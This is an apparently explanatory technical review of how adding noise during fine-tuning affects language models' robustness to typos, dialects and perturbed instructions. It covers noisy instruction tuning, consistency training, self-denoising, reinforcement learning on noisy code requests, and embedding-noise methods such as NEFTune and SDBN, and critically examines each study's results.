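The 30-point gain in Swiss German did not lower performance in standard German. At the 40% level, the program can turn "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" into "colorlses green izeas jsee furkizusly". Like dialect, such text makes the tokenizer cut familiar words into short, unfamiliar pieces, though it resembles no actual dialect. A Swiss user might ask "Isch hüt bewöukt?" for "Ist es heute bewölkt?" ("Is it cloudy today?"). A model that can still connect a fragment or two with the weather will choose the right intent. Srivastava and Chiang had earlier found that the method helps less with tasks that surface clues cannot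 solve.

*BERTwich* proposes adding new layers below and above BERT's own and continuing pretraining on noisy Wikipedia text. This raised the best South Tyrolean result to 97.9%, but in Swiss German it did worse than simply fine-tuning with noise, at 86.1%. It helped more on English film reviews with a typo in every word, where the best accuracy rose from 66.1% to 73.8%, but a program had generated those typos. The extra pretraining also lowered most versions' accuracy on clean English reviews by about two points.

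When a dialect is closer to the standard language, there is less accuracy to gain. Blaschke, Körner and Plank (2025), in *Add Noise, Tasks, or Layers?*, altered letters in 10% to 30% of the words in Norwegian training sentences and tested on 5,500 sentences, most of them in dialect. Three models identified 96.2% to 96.7% of intents correctly without the noise, and training on it added at most 1.2 percentage points. The best noise level differed between models, and between intent detection and slot filling.

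Translation is a harder test, because the model has to understand nearly every word. In *DialUp!*, Bafna, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared how training on random noise and on noise that imitates dialect differences affects translation. For each of six language groups, they fine-tuned only on one well-resourced language, such as Italian for the Romance languages. They tested on a total of 49 related languages and dialects. To produce the realistic noise, their program creates artificial dialects by replacing sounds, endings and short grammatical words with similar-sounding ones, making each replacement consistently throughout a dialect. For example, Italian "accetta con riluttanza" ("accepts reluctantly") becomes "acceddu gen riluttanza".

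For the varieties that the models translated poorly at first, these are the average BLEU gains:

| Fine-tuning data | M2M-100 (1.2 billion parameters) | Aya-23 (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Text with random noise | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Text in artificial dialects | +4.1 | +3.2 |

This test is the closest to current practice because Aya-23 is an instruction-tuned language model. Random noise did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning, while regular noise helped both models. The comparison isn't quite fair to random noise, because the random program only replaced letters and whole words. Karpukhin and colleagues found that replacing letters was the only type of noise that did not help when used alone, and replacing whole words can change the meaning so that the translation no longer fits.

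The benefit of artificial dialects depended on how the real ones differ from the standard. For M2M-100, Romance varieties gained 11.5 points and Arabic varieties only 1.0. Written Arabic dialects differ from the standard mainly in vocabulary, sentence structure and level of formality, which the program hardly imitated. For varieties that the models already translated well, translations improved little or got slightly worse. Bafna and colleagues warn that an improved translation may still be unusable.

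### Which gains transfer

The studies use different scores, but dividing each gain by the loss that the variation caused makes the gains roughly comparable. The dialect figures below are for the 30% noise level.

| Real variation | Task | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| German, French and Czech misspellings at the highest rate (Karpukhin and colleagues) | Translation | 50%, 28% and 21% |
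| Czech sentences from users of a translation site (Náplava and colleagues) | Translation | 49% |
| English misspellings, ATIS and Snips (Krone and colleagues) | Slot labelling | 85% and 80% |
| South Tyrolean and Swiss German (Srivastava and Chiang) | Intent classification | 77% and 80% |

Training on synthetic noise recovered at most half of the performance lost to real errors in translation, but around four fifths in classification and labelling. A classifier can succeed with a few recognizable fragments, while a translation model that misses one word gets that part of the sentence wrong. Most fine-tuned chat models write free text, so the translation results are probably the better guide for them.

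In every row of the table, the real variation changes how words are spelled, whether through error or dialect. Gains were close to zero where people had chosen different words or constructions, as in the Reddit posts, the paraphrases and the Arabic dialects. The exception is the synonyms in ATIS, where training did help, but there the training noise replaced words instead of letters. These results fit the coverage account better than the idea that any noise makes a model more robust in general. The noise has to change the same aspect of the text as the real variation, but the match can be loose, since random deletions helped with omissions that follow German pronunciation.

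Whether noise training is worthwhile depends on how many users write noisy text. In the study by Náplava and colleagues, it gained 3.7 points on users' sentences and lost 0.4 on corrected ones. If scores averaged evenly across sentences, which BLEU scores do only roughly, noise training would raise the overall score once about one sentence in ten was as noisy as those in the test. By one estimate, one in eight programmers' prompts contains a typo, which is only slightly more, and a single typo is usually milder than what the translation site's users wrote.

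These shares would also apply to a much smaller loss today. Most of the models in these experiments performed very poorly on misspelled or dialect text, but GPT-3.5 lost only about four COMET points when every word had a typo. Recovering half of that loss would add about two points, even in this extreme case.

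## Experiments that add noise to the fine-tuning of large language models

Since 2025, several groups have tested whether noise training still helps when noise lowers performance so little, using language models of up to 72 billion parameters. Some of the tests used only clean inputs, and the others used noise generated by programs. The results can therefore show whether a model learns to handle a given kind of noise and how much this reduces its performance on clean text, but not whether the model also gets better at handling errors that people make.

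### Instruction tuning on noisy instructions

The largest experiment is by Alajrami and colleagues. They took four base models, Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and instruction-tuned each on 122,806 examples from three public collections. They made five versions of the training data, with noise in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions, and kept the original responses. Each noisy instruction received one of six changes, in equal shares:

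| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Delete function words | "Translate sentence French" |
| Shuffle a quarter of the words | "following the Summarize paragraph" |
| Delete a quarter of the words | "Which has the correct adjective" |
| Replace a quarter of the words with BERT's guesses | "Which sentence has the following adjective order" |
| Insert words guessed by BERT | "easier than to understand form better" |
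| Misspell a quarter of the words | "Which sntnc has the correct adjectivee order" |

The changes affected only the instruction, so a paragraph to summarize or a list of options stayed intact. Alajrami and colleagues then applied the same six programs to the tests. The main tests were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks.

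The table shows accuracy when every test instruction was noisy. Each cell gives the model's score before tuning, after tuning on clean instructions, and after tuning on noisy instructions only, in that order.

| Model | MMLU, no worked examples | MMLU, five worked examples | BBH, direct answers | BBH, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 66.3 / 66.9 / 67.4 | 68.6 / 68.9 / 69.2 | 14.5 / 43.2 / 42.1 | 54.9 / 50.6 / 53.8 |
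| Llama 8B | 57.5 / 58.5 / 58.7 | 60.8 / 60.7 / 61.2 | 40.1 / 40.7 / 41.2 | 55.0 / 56.5 / 56.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.3 / 77.9 / 78.3 | 80.3 / 80.5 / 80.6 | 15.8 / 57.6 / 58.0 | 68.1 / 70.8 / 70.8 |
| Llama 70B | 67.3 / 69.5 / 70.7 | 68.5 / 71.4 / 72.8 | 51.3 / 53.7 / 55.4 | 68.1 / 70.1 / 70.8 |

Noisy tuning beat clean tuning in 14 of the 16 comparisons, but the average gain was only 0.6 points, and 11 of the 16 differences were smaller than one point. Llama 70B was the only model that gained more than half a point on every test. On MMLU with five worked examples, clean tuning raised its score from 68.5 to 71.4, and noisy tuning raised it to 72.8, an extra gain about half as large. Some of that extra 1.4 points is a general improvement, because the noisy-tuned model also scored half a point higher on unaltered instructions.

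Noise in every test instruction lowered the scores of the clean-tuned models by 7.8 points on average, and noisy tuning recovered about 8% of that loss. In the older experiments on real misspellings and dialect, noise training recovered 21% to 85% of the loss. The comparison is rough, but the newer design should have favoured noise training, because its training and test noise came from the same programs with the same settings.

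Noisy tuning produced its biggest gain over clean tuning with Qwen 7B on BBH with step-by-step reasoning. Clean tuning left the model's score on unaltered instructions almost unchanged (66.7 before, 66.8 after) but lowered its score on noisy ones from 54.9 to 50.6. Tuning with noise in half the instructions brought that score back to 54.8, about where it started. The drop is the clearest sign so far that tuning on clean instructions can make a model more fragile, as the MulTypo comparisons of base and tuned models suggested. But it occurred in only one model and with one way of prompting. The other three models handled noisy BBH instructions better after clean tuning. When Qwen 7B had to answer directly, clean tuning raised its score on noisy instructions from 14.5 to 43.2, while half-noisy tuning raised it slightly less, to 41.9.

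### Why the gains were small

Some of the loss was probably impossible to recover. After fully noisy tuning, Llama 70B correctly answered a question about adjective order when the instruction contained misspellings or lacked function words, but got it wrong when "following" replaced "correct". The edited question was which sentence has "the following adjective order", but no order was given, so it had no definite answer, and such edits amount to label noise in training.

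The training was also light. Alajrami and colleagues made a single pass through the data at a low learning rate, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Even fine-tuning on clean instructions moved most MMLU scores by less than a point, so the type of instruction had little room to make a difference.

Alajrami and colleagues also tuned Llama 8B on one of the three collections after shuffling the words of every instruction. The model then scored 62.3 on unaltered BBH tasks, compared with 60.9 after tuning on the original instructions. The difference is about as large as the reported standard deviations (1.1 and 1.3), and the untuned model scored higher than both, at 65.8. They suggest that the model can infer the task from the rest of the example. If so, the model learned little from the wording of the instructions, and errors in that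 wording would neither help nor harm it much.

They explain the gains with Bishop's argument that noise acts as a regularizer, which predicts better results on unaltered instructions too. On MMLU with five worked examples, adding noise to all the training instructions changed those results by 0 to 0.5 points. On BBH with step-by-step reasoning, three models lost 0.1 or 0.2 points, while Llama 8B gained 3.2. The Llama 8B gain is weak support for Bishop's argument because noise probably didn't cause it. A similar gain appeared with noise in 25% of the training instructions, but not in 50% or 75%. The model scored 63.0, 66.0, 62.7, 62.9 and 66.2 with noise in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the instructions.

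The paper gives standard deviations over three runs, but they are all zero on unaltered MMLU questions, as expected if the researchers trained each model once and tested it three times. The deviations would then include randomness from the test noise but not from training, which could easily produce differences of a few tenths of a point. Training randomness also makes the 14 gains out of 16 weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from only four pairs of tuned models.

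Tuning on noisy instructions did not obviously make the models less safe. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, three of the four models gave more truthful and informative answers after fully noisy tuning. Results on a test of toxic language were mixed, and Qwen 72B did better after clean tuning.

The scores on the third main test, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, cannot be plain accuracy. The clean-tuned Qwen 7B scored 80.6 on unaltered instructions, 12.6 with noise in a quarter of them and 44.6 with noise in all of them. With noise in only a quarter, it should have scored at least 60 from the unaltered problems alone. Every model shows the same pattern, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The noisy scores are roughly proportional to the share of noisy problems, as they would be if only noisy problems could count as correct. The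 paper doesn't explain this, so the scores are not evidence for or against noise training.

### Typos and grammar errors compared with wrong answers

If training on noise does little good, it matters all the more whether it does harm. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* tested this by adding typos, grammar errors or wrong answers to the training data of three models: GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion). The typos affected about 10% of the words in a noisy example. The grammar errors swapped pairs such as "is" and "are" or "a" and "an". These are the results at the highest noise level, 40%:

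| Task | Model | Clean training | Typos | Grammar errors | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (accuracy) | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 75.5 |
| | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 94.3 | 57.7 |
| | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 | 85.1 |
| Questions about a passage (F1) | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 44.0 | 35.7 | 31.6 |
| | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 69.6 | 70.6 | 49.7 |
| | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 83.7 | 86.5 | 73.9 |
| English to French (BLEU) | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
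| | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 44.5 | 44.2 | 42.7 |
| | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.7 | 50.4 |

Training on wrong answers lowered every score in the table, while training on typos and grammar errors mostly changed scores by less than a point. One reason may be that the training loss covered only the answer, so the models learned to produce the wrong answers but not the typos in their input.

All the test inputs were clean, so the study measures how training on noise affects performance on clean text but doesn't measure robustness to typos. In the study's own figures, performance improved in only 12 of 27 comparisons across the three noise levels, although the study states that typos mostly improved it. The largest improvement, GPT-2's on questions about a passage, occurred only at the 40% noise level. At 20% and 30%, the model did slightly worse than after clean training.

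The researchers did not repeat the runs with typos or grammar errors. The only noisy condition they repeated was Llama-2 on sentiment with 40% of the labels flipped, where three further runs gave accuracies of 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The clean models trained with the same random seeds stayed between 94.0% and 94.5%. Chance can therefore produce differences of half a point on the sentiment task, and how much flipped labels reduce this model's accuracy is very uncertain.

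### Adding an adversarial step

Other researchers have combined noisy instructions with stronger training methods. Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing NLU in Large Language Models Using Adversarial Noisy Instruction Tuning*, alter the text and then also disturb the token vectors in a direction chosen to make the model fail. Their method works as follows:

1. Make a noisy copy of the instruction, for example by replacing, inserting or shuffling words, and keep the correct answer.
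2. Measure how far the noisy instructions are from the originals, by counting changed words or by comparing embeddings. The average over the dataset is β, where a larger value means more distortion.
3. Add a small random vector δ₀ to the embeddings of the noisy input, scaled by 1 − β.
4. Find the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and move δ₀ one step that way to get δ₁, within a fixed limit on its length.
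5. Train on the loss for the noisy input plus λ times the loss for the noisy input with δ₁ added, where λ is a chosen weight.

The factor 1 − β makes the adversarial step's initial disturbance, δ₀, smaller when the text is already badly distorted. For example, δ₀ is twice as large with β = 0.2 as with β = 0.6. Since β is an average over the whole dataset, it does not adapt to individual instructions.

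Bai and colleagues tested Gemma 2B, LLaMA2 7B and LLaMA3 8B on eight datasets for tasks such as finding names in a text and classifying news. Fine-tuning on instructions with randomly replaced words raised the average F1 score by 1.0, 1.7 and 1.1 points respectively over ordinary fine-tuning on clean instructions. The largest gain was LLaMA2's on a dataset of relations in scientific papers, from 42.18 to 45.36. Other types of noise usually helped less. The paper marks a few scores as improvements although they are slightly below the baseline, such as Gemma's 91.61 against 91.78 on one name-finding dataset.

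These gains are larger than most of those that Alajrami and colleagues found, but noisy text may not have caused them. Bai and colleagues did not include a model trained on the same noisy instructions without the adversarial step. They report that their method beat three standard forms of adversarial training, which suggests that combining noisy instructions with adversarial training is useful but doesn't separate the effects of the two. They also do not give separate scores for noisy test instructions, so the gains may have little to do with robustness to noise.

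They also tested whether the benefit lasts when a model moves to a new dataset. After training LLaMA2 on one name-finding dataset, they retrained it on 5% of another and tested it on that second dataset. It scored 81.43 with their method and 78.69 without. Because the model was retrained, this tests learning from a few new examples, which is easier than handling a new source with none.

### Training for the same answer to clean and noisy prompts

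Ordinary noise training gives the model a noisy prompt and the right answer, and leaves it to discover that the prompt means the same as a clean one. Consistency training makes this connection explicit by comparing the model's predictions for the two prompts. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, use three prompts for each training example: a clean one, a noisy copy, and a clean prompt for an unrelated task. They append the right answer for the first task to all three and record the probabilities that the model gives to possible tokens at each position in that answer. The loss is

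loss = KL(noisy ‖ clean) − KL(noisy ‖ unrelated)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. Suppose the possible answers are "positive" and "negative". The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.6 after the noisy prompt, 0.9 after the clean one and 0.5 after the unrelated one. The loss is then 0.31 − 0.02 = 0.29. If training changes the three probabilities to 0.88, 0.9 and 0.2, the loss falls to about −1.07.

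A model could satisfy the first term by making two equally wrong predictions or by ignoring its prompt. The second term rules out ignoring the prompt by requiring the model to react differently to an unrelated task. As printed, the formula has no term that directly rewards the right answer.

Yang and colleagues call the method CoIPO. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on noisy prompts and with COIN, an earlier contrastive method that makes the model's internal representations more similar for prompts with the same meaning and less similar for others. The training data came from 25 collections of tasks with fixed answers. The noise consisted of character edits, substituted words and irrelevant additions to the prompt. The table shows accuracy on five classification datasets, first with clean prompts and then averaged over four kinds of noise.

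| Model | Untuned | Fine-tuned on noisy prompts | COIN | CoIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 55.1 / 44.5 | 57.3 / 54.1 | 61.9 / 57.8 | 67.0 / 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.3 / 71.5 | 77.9 / 76.6 | 82.9 / 81.1 | 83.9 / 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.0 / 76.8 | 80.2 / 79.7 | 74.9 / 71.1 | 85.0 / 83.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.2 / 79.5 | 84.2 / 84.0 | 82.8 / 81.5 | 85.4 / 84.9 |

CoIPO had the highest accuracy on noisy prompts for every model. But its lead over ordinary noise training was about as large on clean prompts, so it made the models better at these tasks in general. The lead shrank from nine points for Llama to less than one for the largest Qwen. Qwen 7B was the only model for which CoIPO narrowed the gap between clean and noisy prompts more than ordinary noise training did. For the 72-billion-parameter model, ordinary noise training reduced that gap from 4.7 points to 0.2 with no loss on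 clean prompts, while CoIPO left a gap of 0.6.

Noise training did much better here than in the experiments by Alajrami and colleagues, but these tests were simple classification tasks like those used in training, and the learning rate was ten times higher. No model was fine-tuned only on clean prompts for comparison, so some of the improvement may come from practice with the tasks. Much of Llama's improvement may come from learning the answer format. Before tuning, Llama got only 29.9% right on a dataset that asks whether two questions mean the same thing. Guessing between the two answers would have scored about 50%, so many of its answers were probably in the wrong form.

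On another dataset about paraphrases, ordinary noise training lowered Llama's score on clean prompts from 62.0% to 41.0%, whereas CoIPO raised it to 64.5%.

On prompts without added noise, CoIPO had mixed effects on tasks outside its training data. On school mathematics problems, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen rose from 75.7% to 84.8%, while Llama fell from 7.2% to 6.3%. On a set of programming problems, the two larger Qwen models improved, but the smallest lost almost three points.

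### Repairing the prompt first

A model that can recognize a noisy instruction can also rewrite it before carrying it out. This is called self-denoising, and in its simplest form it requires no training. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) gave the model a noisy instruction, a request to restore the original and a few worked examples. In an iterative version, the model rewrote the instruction up to five times, stopping when the text no longer changed. They also trained a separate version of the model to do the rewriting, using 2,882 pairs of clean and noisy text.

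They tested Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large, an older instruction-tuned model, on three classification tasks. The noise was harsher than random typos, because a search program picked the edits that lowered accuracy the most. The rival methods were these:

- representation alignment: training the model to give noisy and clean text similar vectors in its middle layers
- ensembling: producing five rewritten instructions and taking a majority vote on the answers
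- perplexity smoothing: replacing words until the instruction looks more probable to a language model

The table gives the relative drop caused by each type of noise, averaged over models and tasks.

| Method | Substituted words | Character edits | Accuracy on clean instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | 7.7% | 80.1% |
| Perplexity smoothing | 18.2% | 11.0% | 79.3% |
| Ensembling | 13.0% | 3.7% | 80.0% |
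| Representation alignment | 11.3% | 5.3% | 79.8% |
| Self-denoising | 13.0% | 1.6% | 80.0% |
| Iterative self-denoising | 12.5% | 1.5% | 80.0% |
| Iterative self-denoising, trained | 7.2% | 3.0% | 79.1% |

Without training, self-denoising removed about four fifths of the drop from character edits but only a quarter of the drop from substituted words. Substituting a word, such as "emotion" for "sentiment", leaves a readable sentence, so the model is less likely to change it than a misspelling. Training the rewriter more than halved the drop from substituted words, though its training pairs included the same types of attack as the test, applied to other datasets. This training also lowered accuracy on clean instructions by one point.

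Agrawal and colleagues did not test ordinary noise training, so their experiment does not show whether it works better than self-denoising. Their setup also favors self-denoising. They altered only a fixed instruction that applies to thousands of test items, so the model can repair it once and reuse the result. A chatbot would have to repair every message, which adds delay and creates more chances to change correct text.

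*Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (2024) tested a similar approach on several kinds of noise, including typos, grammatical mistakes and distracting content, with less favourable results. It found that correcting the instructions was difficult, especially for open models.

### Noisy prompts in reinforcement learning

Self-denoising can also supply a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs*, apply this to noisy programming requests for which they have neither a clean version nor a correct solution:

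1. The model rewrites the noisy request. If the length changes by more than half, the method discards the rewrite and uses the original.
2. The model writes 64 programs from the repaired request. Another program groups them by structure, ignoring variable names and layout, and takes one from the largest group as the target.
3. The model writes 32 programs from the noisy request. Half of each program's reward depends on its similarity to the target, a quarter on whether it contains a code block at all, and a quarter on not copying text from the request.
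4. The training step favours the programs with the highest rewards. The whole procedure runs for 100 steps.

At the end, the model should respond to the noisy request as it would to the repaired one, without having to repair it. The researchers applied the method to three coding models and three sets of programming problems, with noise in characters, in words or through paraphrase. The table shows the average change in the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt, compared with giving the noisy request to the original model:

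| Model | Iterative self-denoising | Repair by a 480-billion-parameter model | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | +0.8 | −6.6 | +4.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | +0.4 | −1.9 | +3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | −1.1 | −4.6 | +3.0 |

Self-denoising hardly helped here, unlike in classification. Programming requests are longer and depend on exact details, so a small mistake in the rewrite can ruin the solution. Repair by the much larger model was most harmful on paraphrased requests, lowering scores by 12.6 points on average. In one case, the smallest model's score fell from 46.6% to 0.2%. A drop that large suggests that the rewrites removed something the tests required, such as a function name, rather than just being unclear.

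Some of the gain from reinforcement learning is unrelated to noise. When the researchers left out the repair step and took the target from the noisy request, the smallest model still improved by 1.4 points on average, compared with 4.0 for the full method. Training a model towards its own most common answer can improve its programs even when the request is clean. The study did not include a version trained on clean requests, which would have shown how much of the remaining gain depends on noise. The target can also be wrong, because the method never runs the programs and would reward a bug that most of them share.

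The main results come from models tested on the same noisy requests they had trained on. The gains were smaller when the noise changed between training and testing. After training on paraphrased requests, the smallest model improved by 0.7 points on requests with character noise, compared with 2.5 after training on character noise. For word-level noise, the figures were 1.8 and 4.8. On this set of 164 problems, gains of 0.7 and 1.8 points amount to one and three more solutions. Training on one problem set and testing on another added 1.1 to 1.7 points, or two to three more solutions out of 180. These gains are too small to settle whether the skill transfers, but they fit the coverage account better than the idea that noise makes a model generally robust.

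Real programming requests also have faults that this noise doesn't imitate. The researchers mention missing specifications, contradictory requirements and ambiguous constraints. In such cases, rewarding the model for matching the most common program would teach it to guess when it should ask the user what they meant.

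## Noise added to embeddings instead of text

The methods described so far all add noise to the text. Embedding noise leaves the text unchanged. If it also prepared a model for typos, developers would not need to imitate human errors.

### How NEFTune works

In *NEFTune* (2023), Jain, Chiang and colleagues introduced the best-known of these methods. It adds one operation to ordinary instruction tuning:

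1. Look up the vectors for the tokens of a training example.
2. For each number in those vectors, draw a random number between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely.
3. Multiply the random numbers by α/√(L·d), where L is the number of tokens, d is the length of each vector and α is a chosen strength (5, 10 or 15 in the main experiments).
4. Add the results to the vectors, and train on the usual response.

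After training, the model receives its vectors without noise.

In LLaMA-2-7B, the study's main model, each vector has 4,096 numbers. With α = 5 and a sequence of 512 tokens, the scale is 5/√(512 × 4,096), so the noise changes each number by at most about 0.0035. The total noise in a sequence stays at about α/√3 whatever its length, so shorter sequences get more noise per token. With 50 tokens, the limit on each number's change rises to 0.011.

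The researchers evaluated the models with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. LLaMA-2-7B won 29.79% of the comparisons after ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, and 64.69% after fine-tuning with NEFTune. The average win rate over four training sets rose from 57.71% to 72.80%. A later version of the paper, by Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2024), reports almost the same averages over three random seeds. Scores did not change on the multiple-choice tasks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which test knowledge and reasoning.

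### What a higher win rate measures

The researchers added no noise to the AlpacaEval prompts, so the gain concerns how well a model answers ordinary requests and not how well it copes with misspelled ones. It also comes with much longer answers, which AlpacaEval tends to favour. To find out how much length mattered, Jain and colleagues made an ordinarily tuned model write more:

| LLaMA-1-7B, fine-tuned on Alpaca | Win rate | Average answer length |
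|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.36% | 375 characters |
| The same, prevented from stopping before 250 tokens | 38.58% | 1,111 characters |
| The same, asked for a "long and comprehensive" response | 48.01% | 621 characters |
| NEFTune | 61.99% | 1,058 characters |

The NEFTune paper concludes that length alone can't explain the gain. But asking for a longer answer closed about half of the gap, even though those answers were still much shorter than NEFTune's. The answers that matched NEFTune's in length came from a model that was not allowed to stop, so they probably contained padding. Neither comparison shows how an ordinarily tuned model would score if it wrote good answers of 1,000 characters.

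The size of the gain also depends on the judge. When ChatGPT replaced GPT-4 as judge, LLaMA-2-7B's win rate on Alpaca rose by 14 points (from 48.26% to 62.55%) instead of 35. The researchers also compared 140 pairs of answers themselves and preferred NEFTune's answer in 88 cases and the other in 30. That is a win rate of 74.6%, compared with 92.8% when GPT-4 judged such pairs. NEFTune probably improved the answers, but by less than GPT-4's judgments suggest.

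### SymNoise, FreeLB and R3F

SymNoise, which Yadav (2025) introduced in *Understanding and Improving Noisy Embedding Techniques in Instruction Finetuning*, trains on two copies of each example with the same target response. It draws −1 or 1 at random for each number in the embedding vectors, scales the result to match NEFTune's noise, adds it to one copy and subtracts it from the other. A model that gives the same output for x + ε and x − ε has no overall slope between those two points. The first-order effects of the noise cancel within every pair, while in Bishop's expansion they cancel only on average over many draws.

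SymNoise raised the AlpacaEval win rate on Alpaca from NEFTune's 64.69% to 69.04%, again with longer answers. The same model's MMLU accuracy was 47.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, 47.7% with NEFTune and 47.9% with SymNoise. Adding the −1 or 1 noise without subtracting it from a second copy did no better than NEFTune, so the pairing seems to matter. But Yadav did not test two copies with unrelated noise, so part of the gain may come from processing each example twice.

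NEFTune borrowed its scaling rule from an earlier adversarial method. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, look for the disturbance δ that harms the model most and train the model to withstand it:

minimize over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, L is the loss and ε limits the size of the disturbance. FreeLB starts from a random disturbance δ and moves it several times in the direction that raises the loss fastest, pulling it back whenever it exceeds the limit. Each move requires a pass through the network, which also yields a change to the parameters. FreeLB averages these changes over all the moves and updates the model once. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks with clean inputs, this raised BERT's average score from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of the larger RoBERTa from 88.5 to 88.8. The paper describes the disturbances as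 "not possible in the text domain" and does not try to produce realistic text.

R3F drops the search for the worst disturbance. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, add ordinary random noise z and penalize any change in the model's predictions p:

loss = L(θ) + λ · [ KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + z)) + KL(p(x + z) ‖ p(x)) ]

If the model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 without noise, and noise changes them to 0.8 and 0.2, the term in brackets is 0.081. If noise changes them only to 0.89 and 0.11, the term is 0.001. CoIPO compares predictions for clean and noisy text in a similar way. By the paper's count, R3F needs a third more computation than ordinary fine-tuning, while FreeLB needs at least twice as much.

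R3F is meant to preserve what the base model has learned, since fine-tuning can narrow a model's internal representations to what the new task requires. To test this, Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge sentiment, froze it, and trained a single new layer on top for each of six other tasks. The frozen representations worked better for those tasks after R3F, or a variant of it, than after ordinary fine-tuning.

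Random noise can work better than a search for the worst disturbance. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-1-7B on a harder set of instructions, FreeLB, which searches for the worst disturbance, raised the win rate from 62.30% to 63.48%, while NEFTune, which adds random noise, raised it to 67.45%, with ChatGPT as judge. Later methods also add noise deeper in the network. In *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) added noise to selected hidden layers, but the best noise level and choice of layers varied between models and tasks.

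### Adversarial noise with little training data

*Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) makes the strongest claims that embedding noise helps with noisy text. The paper is about parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods such as LoRA, which train only a small set of parameters. Its method, SDBN, moves each number in the token vectors by 0.0001 in the direction that raises the loss, then trains on the result. With LoRA, this makes each training step about 40% slower.

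They tested BERT and DeBERTa, a newer model of the same kind, on classifying bank customers' questions (Banking77), general questions, newsgroup posts and film reviews. The table shows how many points of accuracy SDBN added for DeBERTa on a small subset of Banking77. BitFit trains only the constants that the network adds at each layer, and Adapter trains small extra layers.

| Training method | Clean | Words replaced | Words deleted | Words swapped |
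|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | +23.6 | +18.8 | +18.7 | +17.1 |
| BitFit | +16.0 | +11.2 | +12.8 | +11.3 |
| Adapter | +13.3 | +9.4 | +9.8 | +6.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | +1.3 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.8 |

SDBN improves accuracy on noisy text. But in every row the gain is largest on clean text, so the drop from clean to noisy text grew. This is consistent with SDBN making better use of a few examples without making the model less sensitive to errors in the text.

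### Whether embedding noise amounts to realistic edits

Cohen and colleagues explain the gains differently. They argue that noise in the embeddings can be interpreted as realistic edits, such as swapping two words, inserting a token or deleting a character. In their measurements, these edits changed a sentence's embedding by small amounts spread evenly over its dimensions, much as their noise does.

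The argument does not hold for the vectors that SDBN adds noise to. Inserting a token lengthens the sequence, which noise added to existing vectors cannot do. Swapping "my card" to "card my" keeps the length but puts a different vector in each position. The swapped version would fall within SDBN's noise only if the vectors for "my" and "card" differed by no more than 0.0001 in every dimension. An embedding of a whole sentence can change very little after such an edit, because it blends the edited tokens with all the others. Making the noise large enough to include real edits doesn't seem possible either, since BERT with LoRA reached 72.86% accuracy on Banking77 at a step of 0.0001 but only 4.41% at 0.01.

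Jain and colleagues tested whether NEFTune's noise turns one token into another. They added noise to the embeddings of 5,200 Alpaca examples and looked up the token nearest to each noisy vector. The nearest token was still the original one at every noise strength used in their experiments. They describe the noise as mostly disturbing vectors within the space that belongs to each token.

Cohen and colleagues themselves note that typos which split a token usually fall outside the region their noise covers. For such errors they created SDBN-h, which uses the gradient to pick a harmful one-character edit and trains on the edited text for part of each batch. They compared the methods on BLESS, a dataset of word pairs in which the model has to identify how the two words are related:

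| Training method | Clean | Letter deleted | Letters swapped | Letter doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 89.81% | 60.67% | 56.82% | 68.51% |
| NEFTune | 89.08% | 61.19% | 57.22% | 69.42% |
| SDBN | 89.83% | 60.84% | 57.22% | 68.66% |
| SDBN-h | 89.61% | 65.14% | 62.80% | 72.54% |

Typos lowered the ordinary model's score by 21 to 33 points. NEFTune and SDBN recovered less than one point of that, which is within the variation between runs. SDBN-h recovered 4 to 6 points, although its training included the same kinds of edit as the test. Word pairs are a hard case because a misspelled word has no surrounding sentence to help identify it.

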